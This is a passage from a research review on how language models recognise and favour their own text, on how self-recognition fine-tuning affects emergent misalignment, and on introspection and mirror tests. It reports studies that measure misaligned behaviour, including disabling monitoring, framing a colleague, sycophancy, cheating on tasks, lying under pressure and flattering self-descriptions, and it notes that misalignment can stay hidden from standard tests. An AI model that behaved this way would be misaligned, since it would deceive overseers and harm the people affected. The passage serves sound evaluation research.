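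In the second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they found 40 pairs in which it had given one of its own sets and another model's set almost the same score. They presented every set both as "your own selection" and as the choice of "another language model". This gave four scores per pair, and the table shows their means.

| Who chose the set | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
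|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by 0.43 points, and the true source had no significant effect. The researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own scores, so the lack of a source effect confirms that the matching worked and isn't further evidence against self-preference. Only the label can therefore explain the shift.

All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own than to sets labeled as another model's. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, for example, rose by 0.30 and fell by 0.34. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. The prompt also said that the chooser had picked the sentences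 as the most useful ones, so a judge may have scored sets labeled as its own higher to be consistent with that choice, apart from any favoritism.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labeled test with research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label thus seems to bias judges toward their own ideas on some criteria and against them on others.

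Labels like "your own selection" are more informative than the model names that Panickssery and colleagues put on news summaries, because they don't name a model. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favor itself and Gemini to disfavor itself, although both were probably responding to reputation.

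Chae and colleagues also argue that their results count against familiarity as a cause, since each judge's own sets should have been the most familiar to it. The argument holds for the effect of labels, because the same set gets different scores when only its label changes. It is weaker for the unlabeled test, because they didn't measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of someone else's sentences may be hard for a judge to predict even if the judge chose them.

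### Favoring relatives

Awuni and colleagues tested predictability more directly, using judges that saw answers by related models but never their own. One judge from each of four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared answers from all four families. With 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two presentation orders and four judges, this gave 9,312 verdicts.

For each judge j and family c, let P(j, c) be the average support that j gave to c's answers, where a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a tie 0.5. If the judge chose different answers in the two orders, the pair counts as a tie. Because some families' answers are better than others, a judge's support for its own family should be compared with the other judges' support for that family. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the three other judges gave them 0.421, so the Yi judge favored them by 7.6 points. Comparing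 the Yi judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, which averaged 0.501, would miss this bias. The same comparison puts the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were the best. Measured against the other judges, its bias was also 7.6 points.

Under the second method, all four judges favored their own family, with margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The average margin, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the AlpacaEval top ten, although the two scales differ. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, the panel reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Controlling for quality, including with human annotators' judgments, did not reduce the effect.

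The judges found text by their relatives much easier to predict, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4 for other families' text. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, but remained significant. This supports Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, with a control for quality that their study lacked. Awuni and colleagues stress that the estimate isn't causal. Something else, such as similar training, could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing. Recognition could also play a part, because a judge might mistake a relative's text for its own, but the researchers didn't ask the judges about authorship.

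### Résumés

Self-preference in hiring could harm people who have nothing to do with AI development, because applicants use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés from before such tools were common. Several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé. The rest stayed the same, so both versions described the same candidate. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one or another model's and picked the stronger.

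After adjusting for differences in quality, the researchers found that the larger models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67% to 82%. This figure is how often a model picks its own summary minus how often it picks the other one, so 82% means that it picks its own in 91% of pairs of equal quality. The adjustment relied on measurable features such as length, tone and word choice, and on 18 human annotators for some of the models. It may have missed part of the difference in quality.

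Preferences between models were much less consistent. DeepSeek V3 favored its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69% and over GPT-4o's by 28%, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for AI text in general, which Żatuchin also found in another dataset.

The cause of this preference makes little difference to job applicants. Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

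### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to have the judge reason before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the least. When Roytburg and colleagues retested step-by-step reasoning with their control, reasoning reduced the remaining difference on MMLU for all five judges they tested. On math, the difference grew for three of them, and for Qwen2.5 14B it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Reasoning can make a judge more accurate overall without making its remaining mistakes less one-sided.

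Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. They wanted to prevent one stylistic feature from deciding the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average among the strongly biased judges.

Xu and colleagues tried telling the judge to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its content, and they tried having it vote together with smaller, less biased models. These measures cut the judge's preference for its own text over human text by 17% to 63%. The researchers describe them as targeting self-recognition, but the reductions don't show that recognition caused the bias. Telling a judge to focus on content also makes style matter less, and adding less biased judges dilutes any bias, whatever its cause.

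In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores instead of the judge. They had judges rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a win counts for more against a stronger opponent. Judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges. They then trained a small neural network to bring all judges closer to their consensus by reweighting each comparison, using features such as how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. Afterwards, self-ratings ranged from 15% below to 4% above the other judges' average, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't correct a bias that most judges share. A preference for AI text could be such a bias.

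### How much recognition can explain

The label experiment shows that a stated author changes a judge's scores. For recognition to cause self-preference in unlabeled text, the judge must also work out the author for itself. If an inferred author has the same effect as a stated one, the advantage of a judge's own text should be roughly

label effect × (claim rate on own text − claim rate on others' text).

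For the eight judges that discriminated between sets, the label effect was 0.47 points. If a judge's own guess about authorship had the same effect, a judge that claimed to have written 40% of its own sets and 10% of the others would favor its own by 0.47 × 0.30 = 0.14 points. Without labels, the eight judges favored their own sets by at most about 0.06 points (the top of the 95% interval), which corresponds to a difference in claim rates of at most 0.13. So either they hardly recognized their own sets, or their guesses about authorship affect their scores less than labels do.

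The same reasoning suggests that recognition adds little when judges compare models' texts. Most of the models Bai and colleagues tested could barely tell their own writing from other models' writing, so a judge that favored text it believed was its own would favor its actual text only slightly more often than a rival's. Recognition could matter more against human text, which Llama 3.1 70B rarely mistook for its own. The résumé study also found its largest and most consistent effects against human writers, but a plain preference for AI text would produce the same pattern.

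The best evidence that recognition causes preference is still the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 and Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment, in which small edits to a judge's answer reduced both recognition and preference. Neither experiment included the control that removed most of the measured bias in Roytburg and colleagues' study, which replaced a judge's inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models. A stronger test would first ask the judge which answers it had written and then make the same replacement. If recognition is the cause, the judge should favor its own inferior answers over the substitutes mainly where it claims to have written them. Roytburg and colleagues did not ask their judges about authorship.

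## Training recognition up or down and its effect on misalignment

Training a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

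In *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a model's self-recognition affects misalignment. The 2024 fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 was used to test the effect on the model's preferences. Either before or after the training that caused misalignment, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B to recognize their own summaries or to be confused about them.

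### The training sets and the measures

The recognition set has 2,000 examples. Each contains a news article from XSUM, the model's own summary and one by Claude 2.1, and the model learns to answer with the digit that labels its own summary. The "identity confusion" set has the same format, but the researchers chose the digit at random, so the answer doesn't depend on which summary the model wrote.

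To cause misalignment, the researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences. The aesthetic statements are harmless, but earlier work had found that training on them also causes misalignment. GPT-4.1 was trained only on the aesthetic statements because OpenAI's training service rejected the other two datasets.

The researchers averaged four measures of misalignment, each from 0 to 1. The first is the error rate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. The second is the share of misaligned answers to eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly. The third and fourth are how often, in workplace scenarios, the model tries to disable monitoring of its actions and how often it tries to frame a human colleague.

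### What the harmful training did to recognition

Before measuring any remedy, the researchers tested whether the models could recognize their own summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The training that caused misalignment had pushed recognition close to chance in all three models, although nothing in the three training datasets concerns authorship. Judging by eye, the summaries had changed little, so the models seem to have become worse at recognizing their text rather than started writing differently.

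The models also stopped answering "Who are you?" consistently. The table shows how often their answers included the name of the model or its developer, and how many groups of similar answers there were.

| Training data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 1 group | 100%, 1 group | 100%, 2 groups |
| Aesthetic preferences | 2%, 73 groups | 57%, 67 groups | 1%, 86 groups |
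| Risky financial advice | not tested | 40%, 62 groups | 32%, 60 groups |
| Bad medical advice | not tested | 95%, 10 groups | 37%, 44 groups |

Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment breaks up a model's character rather than replacing it with a single evil one. Some of this breakup may just reflect a learned habit of announcing odd tastes. After training on the aesthetic data, GPT-4.1 answered "Who are you?" by saying, for example, that it loved Minions in tuxedos. The model may respond this way to any short personal question, and each new taste then counts as another identity.

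Models can also become misaligned while their identity stays intact. This happened when GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, judging by the same kind of measurement. Interventions aimed at how the model describes itself worked less well on it.

### Reversing misalignment

GPT-4.1's average misalignment was 0.03 originally and 0.49 after training on the aesthetic data. Recognition training lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. The effect is therefore not specific to recognition. Recognition training also left more errors on TruthfulQA than the other kinds of training (0.25 against 0.12 to 0.15). TruthfulQA is a quarter of the average, so those errors contribute about 0.06, which is most of the remaining misalignment.

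The researchers expected this because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. On Qwen, recognition training was the weakest of the four remedies. On Seed, it worked better than general knowledge on all three datasets, but correct advice usually worked better than both.

Tagade and colleagues propose that harmless training reverses misalignment only when it restores an ability that the earlier training damaged. They tested this by training Qwen to count words after it had been trained on medical, aesthetic or financial data. The medical data had improved Qwen's counting, and the counting practice did not reduce its misalignment. The aesthetic data had made its counting much worse, and the practice partly reversed the misalignment. The financial data had made its counting only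 slightly worse, yet the reversal was large. The researchers suppose that the practice also restored other abilities in that case. This explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and the evidence comes from only three datasets and one model.

Tagade and colleagues' remedies may also have hidden some of the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models passed the usual tests but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the earlier training, such as a request to format the reply as a Python string. The four measures that Tagade and colleagues averaged contain no such cues, so they could have missed this kind of misalignment.

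### Preventing misalignment

Giving the harmless training first is a harder test because the later training can undo it. In this test on GPT-4.1, all four remedies lowered average misalignment, but only recognition training improved every measure. Training on either set of correct advice worsened TruthfulQA scores, while training on general knowledge improved them but worsened the monitoring measure.

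On Qwen, recognition training gave the lowest misalignment for the aesthetic and financial data. Training on correct advice, the best remedy once a model was already misaligned, left Qwen more misaligned than no preventive training when the financial data followed. On Seed, recognition training worked best for the aesthetic and medical data, and correct medical advice worked best for the financial data. Recognition training was therefore the most consistent option, though not always the most effective, and it never made misalignment substantially worse.

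The researchers infer that recognition training strengthens the model's character, but their results with different prompts complicate this. The recognition examples had their own system prompt, which described the model as a summarizer of news articles. In earlier runs scored only on TruthfulQA, the team replaced it with whatever prompt the harmful training used. If recognition training worked by strengthening the model's usual identity, this should have helped, but the protection became weaker in GPT-4.1 and Qwen. The team suggested that the separate prompt had created a decoy identity, which absorbed the harmful training. That would still be useful, but it would protect the model by diverting the harmful training rather than by strengthening the model's character.

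### Training with random labels

Identity confusion training usually increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after training on harmful data. There are no scores for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version that had been through both kinds of training. Tagade and colleagues treat these rejections as a sign of severe misalignment. They are some evidence of it, since the version trained only on aesthetic preferences had passed, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much the rejected models failed.

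Random labels may worsen misalignment for a reason unrelated to identity. Training on them penalizes the model for using what it knows about the pair, without rewarding any particular behavior. No control trained the model on the same number of random answers to a neutral question, such as which summary is longer. If that worsened misalignment by the same amount, confusion about identity would not be needed to explain the result.

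The team's experiments with Qwen's system prompt also suggest that identity plays a role. Qwen's software inserts a default system prompt, "You are Qwen", whenever the training data has none. Removing it during the harmful training lowered misalignment for all three datasets, and more than halved it for the financial one. This could be a case of conditional misalignment, since the prompt was still present in the tests, which therefore no longer matched the training context. However, misalignment rose only a little when the prompt was removed from the tests too. It remains unclear whether the prompt matters because it names Qwen or because it is a fixed text that the model has seen throughout post-training.

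### Misaligned models that disown their harmful answers

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko found evidence that harmful training does not simply destroy a model's ability to tell which answers are typical of it. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow harmful datasets, had each resulting model answer 350 questions on subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and used a judge model to rate how harmful each answer was.

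For the output-recognition test, the original Qwen wrote a counterpart to every answer, similar in length and style but opposite in harmfulness. The trained model was then asked which of the two it would be more likely to produce.

Models trained on financial, sports and medical advice identified 99%, 93% and 88% of their harmful answers as their own, respectively, but identified their harmless answers at or below chance. Weckauff and colleagues call these models coherent personas. The model trained on insecure code showed the reverse pattern, identifying 97% of its harmless answers and 14% of its harmful ones, and models trained on legal or security data behaved similarly. In every trial, these "inverted" models also chose a description of an aligned AI over one of a misaligned AI as the better match for themselves. In ten attempts at each question, they still gave at least one harmful answer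 to 65% to 97% of the questions.

Llama 3.1 70B showed a weaker version of the same split.

| Llama's training data | Own harmless answers claimed | Own harmful answers claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 59% | 90% |
| Extreme sports | 59% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 57% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 88% | 25% |
| Security | 71% | 30% |
| Legal | 65% | 41% |

(The harmless figures for the first three rows rest on only six to eight answers each.)

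The test can't separate recognition from a fixed preference for harmless or harmful answers. The two options always differ in harmfulness, so a model that always picks the harmless one will claim all its harmless answers and none of its harmful ones without recognizing anything. Averaging the two columns removes this bias and gives 51% to 57% for the three inverted Llama models, barely above chance.

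A model can even be correct to disown a harmful answer, because it is asked which answer it is more likely to give. Suppose the insecure-code version of Qwen gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every question. It would then give at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the questions, which matches the observed figure, even though the harmless answer is more likely on every question. Real rates surely vary between questions, so the true overall rate of harmful answers is probably above 10%, but the test would need to compare each claim with the model's rate on that question.

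The split limits what we can infer from Tagade and colleagues' results. Two datasets can cause similar amounts of harm but have opposite effects on what a model says about itself, so a model's self-description is not a reliable measure of how misaligned it is.

### Whether the models lost abilities in general

Tagade and colleagues state that whether their method works does not depend on whether picking one's own summary is genuine self-knowledge. That is a fair position for a remedy, but it means the remedy's success is not evidence of self-knowledge. The comparison summaries all came from Claude 2.1, so a model could learn to reject Claude's style without learning its own. GPT-4.1's summaries were also consistently longer than Claude's, so for that model, picking its own summary was the same task as picking the longer one. In Qwen and Seed, where the two tasks differ, training them to pick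 the longer summary had almost no effect on TruthfulQA scores, which at least shows that the paired format alone was not what helped.

A simpler explanation for all these findings is that the harmful training damages many abilities at once. Recognition, truthfulness and good behavior would then decline together, and almost any sensible training would restore them. One possible mechanism is the catastrophic forgetting discussed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), where new training overwrites what a model learned before. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned, and that stopping training early avoids both the misalignment and the loss of truthfulness in most cases.

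The misalignment measures make the problem worse. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may come from ignorance as easily as from dishonesty, and TruthfulQA makes up a quarter of the average in Tagade and colleagues' study. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that common misalignment scores can mix up misalignment with lost capability.

However, the fine-tuning does not seem to have damaged all of the models' abilities. After training on the medical data, Qwen counted words better, although its self-recognition fell to near chance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports no detectable loss on 228 general-knowledge questions after four model families were trained on insecure code, though a sample of that size could miss a loss of a few points. GPT-4o also still followed instructions perfectly on a simple table-lookup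 task.

Fine-tuning on insecure code did make the models worse at playing characters. Costa and Vicente had the models answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per persona. After the fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and all four model families answered less consistently within a persona. They call this persona-model collapse, a deterioration in the mechanisms that represent characters and keep them distinct. It could plausibly damage recognition too, if a model judges authorship by comparing its current character with the Assistant, as G. proposed for Llama.

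Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, the control, so most of the loss came from further training of any kind. By contrast, almost no misalignment appeared when Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on the same prompts with harmless answers. If recognition is like consistency, it might also fall sharply after harmless training, and its fall after harmful training would then be little evidence about the cause of misalignment.

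Some researchers doubt that a model's character is the best explanation for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a misaligned model gives more evil answers to prompts that are closer to the training data in the original model's representations (an average rank correlation of −0.73 with distance). They argue that this pattern is unlike a change of persona. *Position* (2026) reports 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones after training on aesthetic preferences, and notes that such results don't distinguish a changed persona from weakened safety training or lost capability.

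Researchers could help decide between these accounts by measuring recognition and misalignment at many points during the harmful training, and during harmless training of equal length. If recognition drops while the model still behaves well, or drops just as far after harmless training, the drop is probably a side effect. If recognition drops only under harmful training and shortly before the misbehavior begins, the case for a causal role is much stronger.

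## What a passed test says about a self-model

A self-model is a representation of itself that a system uses to guide its behavior. A person who finds an old diary entry may recognize the style, but they also know that they wrote it. A language model that passes a self-recognition test may have similar knowledge of its authorship, but it could also pass without it.

### Four readings of a passed test

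On the weakest reading, a passed test shows only that the model can separate two sets of texts that differ in some consistent way, and that it happens to label its own texts correctly. If so, it should stop passing once that difference is removed. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama 3 8B lost most of its ability to tell its own writing from other models', so much of that ability probably depended on length.

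Under the familiarity explanation, a model identifies a text as its own when it finds the text easy to predict. The answer therefore depends on which model is judging, since each chooses the text it predicts best, whereas judges that follow a rule about length all choose the same text. A model that relies on familiarity should also identify easy texts as its own when it didn't write them. Llama 3.1 70B did not do this with famous texts it had memorized, although its answers when it played characters fit a version of the explanation that compares how easy a text is to predict in each role.

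A model may instead have learned facts about its own style, much as it learned facts about Hemingway's. It would then reject an easy text in another style and claim a harder one in its own. But any equally able reader that learned the same facts would do just as well. Claude Opus 5.5's results fit this prediction, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the developer of Opus's texts more often than Opus did.

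On the strongest reading of a passed test, the model represents itself as the author of the text. If so, its answer should change when researchers change how the text was produced but not the text itself. Lindsey came closest to showing this when he changed Claude's earlier activations and so made it accept a prefilled word as intentional. That experiment took place within one conversation, and in a new one a model can at most judge that it would have written the text.

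### Beating an equally able outsider

Privileged access is knowledge a model has of itself that an equally able outsider could not get from the same evidence. A model that correctly identifies itself as GPT-4o doesn't show privileged access, because its developer probably put the name in its training data or prompt, and anyone who saw these would know it too.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models have such access to their own behavior. They asked each model what it would do in a hypothetical situation. One question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the model's completion. Another asked whether the number it would add to a sequence would be odd or even. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers checked their predictions by giving them the actual tasks.

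Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model on the same examples. They tested both on datasets they had kept out of training.

| Model whose behavior is the target | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
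| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the weaker GPT-3.5, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

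The researchers also changed the behavior of a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training didn't ask the model anything about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A fixed, memorized self-description would have kept matching the old behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would answer and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, better than by guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give up an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama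 was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

### Disputes over privileged access

A model may predict itself better than another model can without introspecting, because it resembles itself more than it resembles a model with a different architecture and training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They measured which of two sentences a model found more probable, then asked it which was better English. If models had privileged access, a model's answers should have followed its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. They did not, and the same was true when the models chose between two possible next words. However, the researchers did not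 train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also failed before they had such training.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that infers its state from its own output to a patient who reads a thermometer and announces a fever, which anyone holding the thermometer could do. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and judge whether their temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. After being told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models'.

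Newer results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behavior and each other's, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behavior more than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B learned to describe its own internal features from far fewer examples than Qwen3 8B needed to describe Llama's. The similarity objection applies to this last result too, since Llama's features are already in the form that Llama's layers use.

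Singh and colleagues argue that strong introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. In second-order computation, the model has a representation about its other representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal states, but this isn't considered introspection. A model that simulates itself could outperform every outsider without any second-order representation.

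### The criterion applied to text

Researchers could test for privileged access to authorship by giving two equally able models the same labeled examples of the first model's writing and asking both to pick out new texts by that model. They would then repeat the test with the roles reversed. If each model does better on its own texts, writing them gives it some advantage. If not, recognition needs only facts about style that any reader could learn. The fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 on its own summaries lacked this control because the researchers trained no other model on the same labels.

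A model has access to the probability it assigns to each word it reads, which most outsiders lack. Outsiders without the weights can only estimate these probabilities, but anyone with the weights can get them by running the model on the text, which takes no more computation than the model's own reading. If privileged access requires that outsiders need more computation to get the same information, an open model may have no privileged access to these probabilities, while a commercial model has it relative to the public but not to its developer.

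Lindsey defines introspective awareness as requiring that a model's report about its internal state be accurate and depend causally on that state through a route other than the model's own output. In ordinary self-recognition, a model sees its text in a new conversation and has only that output as evidence, so even a perfect score would not show introspective awareness in this sense.

### Models that describe assistants in general

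A model that knew its own style might also be able to describe it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models describe their own behavior, using nine evaluations of traits such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. For each of 12 model configurations, they measured how often each behavior occurred across conditions, such as different exam subjects. They asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measurements.

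| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

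When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions about itself fit other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models did not describe themselves detectably better, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

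The result is not completely negative, because predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behavior after the researchers accounted for other models' behavior. They warn that this could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that nothing in training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They also distinguish a single response, which a model can represent while producing it, from a rate across many situations, which it never represents all at once. Habits of style are such rates, so a model could respond correctly to one of its own texts without being able to say how often it uses a particular phrase.

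A model may therefore recognize its own text even if it can't describe its style, which would suggest that it relies on familiarity or on cues it can't report. A good description would not prove much either, because "clear, structured and polite" fits most assistants. A better test would be to give the model's self-description to a second model and see whether it helps the second model find the first one's texts more than a description of assistants in general does.

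### The mirror test

The best-known test of self-recognition in animals is the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup Jr. developed in 1970. Researchers let an animal get used to a mirror, then anesthetize it and mark a part of its body that it can't normally see, such as its forehead. If the animal wakes, looks in the mirror and touches or examines the mark on its own body, they conclude that it recognizes the reflection as itself. Great apes, dolphins, elephants and magpies have passed.

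An animal can fail the mark test for reasons other than a lack of self-awareness. Gorillas, for example, treat eye contact as aggression and avoid looking at the reflected face (Oktar, Okur and Turkan, 2020). Researchers also disagree about what a pass shows, especially since a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, appeared to pass. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* offers three interpretations: the fish didn't pass, it passed and is self-aware, or it passed but this doesn't show self-awareness.

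de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that the marks physically irritated the fish and that their behavior was ambiguous. He argued that self-awareness comes in degrees, and that treating the test as pass or fail hides this. In reply, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, marked 14 new fish in brown. All 14 scraped their throats, but only when a mirror was present, which irritation alone would not explain.

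In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) then showed the fish photographs. Fish that had never seen a mirror attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers. After passing the mirror test, they attacked pictures of their own face less, even when it was on a stranger's body, but they still attacked strangers' faces on their own body. The researchers conclude that the fish had a mental image of their own face.

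A pass may require only such an image. *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* distinguishes public self-awareness, which concerns what others can also observe, from private self-awareness, and notes that the mark test is inconclusive about the private kind. Others can likewise observe a model's text.

### Mirrors made of text

Oktar and colleagues proposed a four-stage mirror test for chatbots but ran no experiment. A chatbot first talks to a different program, then to a copy of itself, and then to a "mirror" that returns its own messages. In the last stage, it sends its output to itself without outside help, which they compare to an inner voice. They point out that a perfect copy of a deterministic chatbot would give exactly the replies it expects, so no finite conversation could distinguish the copy from a mirror.

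Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki ran a textual version in *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025). Five chatbots answered ten questions, and each then had to find its own set of answers among the five. Claude, Gemini and Copilot scored 100%, ChatGPT-4 scored 50% and Perplexity 25%. Perplexity needed four guesses, so the score appears to be one divided by the number of guesses. Five chatbots guessing at random would include at least three that were right the first time in about 6% of such experiments. The chatbots could also have looked up their answers if the whole test took place in one conversation.

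*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proposes a "Mirror Test" that measures whether a model knows that it is an AI, rather than whether it recognizes its own writing. In one prompt, a friend wants to meet for coffee, and the model passes by showing that it knows it can't go. A model can learn that it is an AI from its training data.

Ziliotto, Beneduce and Lepri (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, stayed closer to Gallup's design by putting agents that process images and text in an environment with a mirror. In some variations, they removed the mirror, blocked the reflection or added misleading cues. Stronger models used the reflection to decide what to do, while weaker ones often looked at the reflection but misidentified it or learned nothing about themselves from it. Some models spoke about themselves without using what the mirror showed, so the researchers warn against treating such language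 as evidence of self-identification.

Most textual versions of the mirror test leave out the mark, which gives the animal new information about itself that it can get only from the mirror. A closer equivalent would be to fine-tune a model to have a new habit, without telling it, and test whether it attributes that habit to itself after reading its own text. Binder and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they changed a model's behavior, but the model did not read its own output.

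### Which self the model recognizes

An animal has one continuous body, so the mirror test has a clear correct answer. A language model is a set of weights that many computers can run at once, in conversations that share no memory. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, points out that a chat product may combine several model calls with databases, prompts and search tools, yet the user sees a single "I". That "I" could refer to the service, the model, the session or a character. The table shows how the answer to "Did you write this?" depends on what "you" refers to.

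| Text shown to the Assistant | Same weights? | Same model family? | Same character? | In the record as its own message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary by another running copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A summary by the previous version | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A summary by the same model as a pirate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Words that a developer put in its reply | No | No | Depends on the wording | Yes |

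Researchers usually count a text as a model's own if the same weights wrote it, but this definition doesn't match how models answer. Llama 3.1 70B mostly judged authorship by character, and the models that Li and colleagues tested had to rely on the record of the conversation. A model can therefore pass one test and fail another without contradicting itself, so researchers need to state which author counts as correct before scoring the answers.

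### The deflationary case and the functional case

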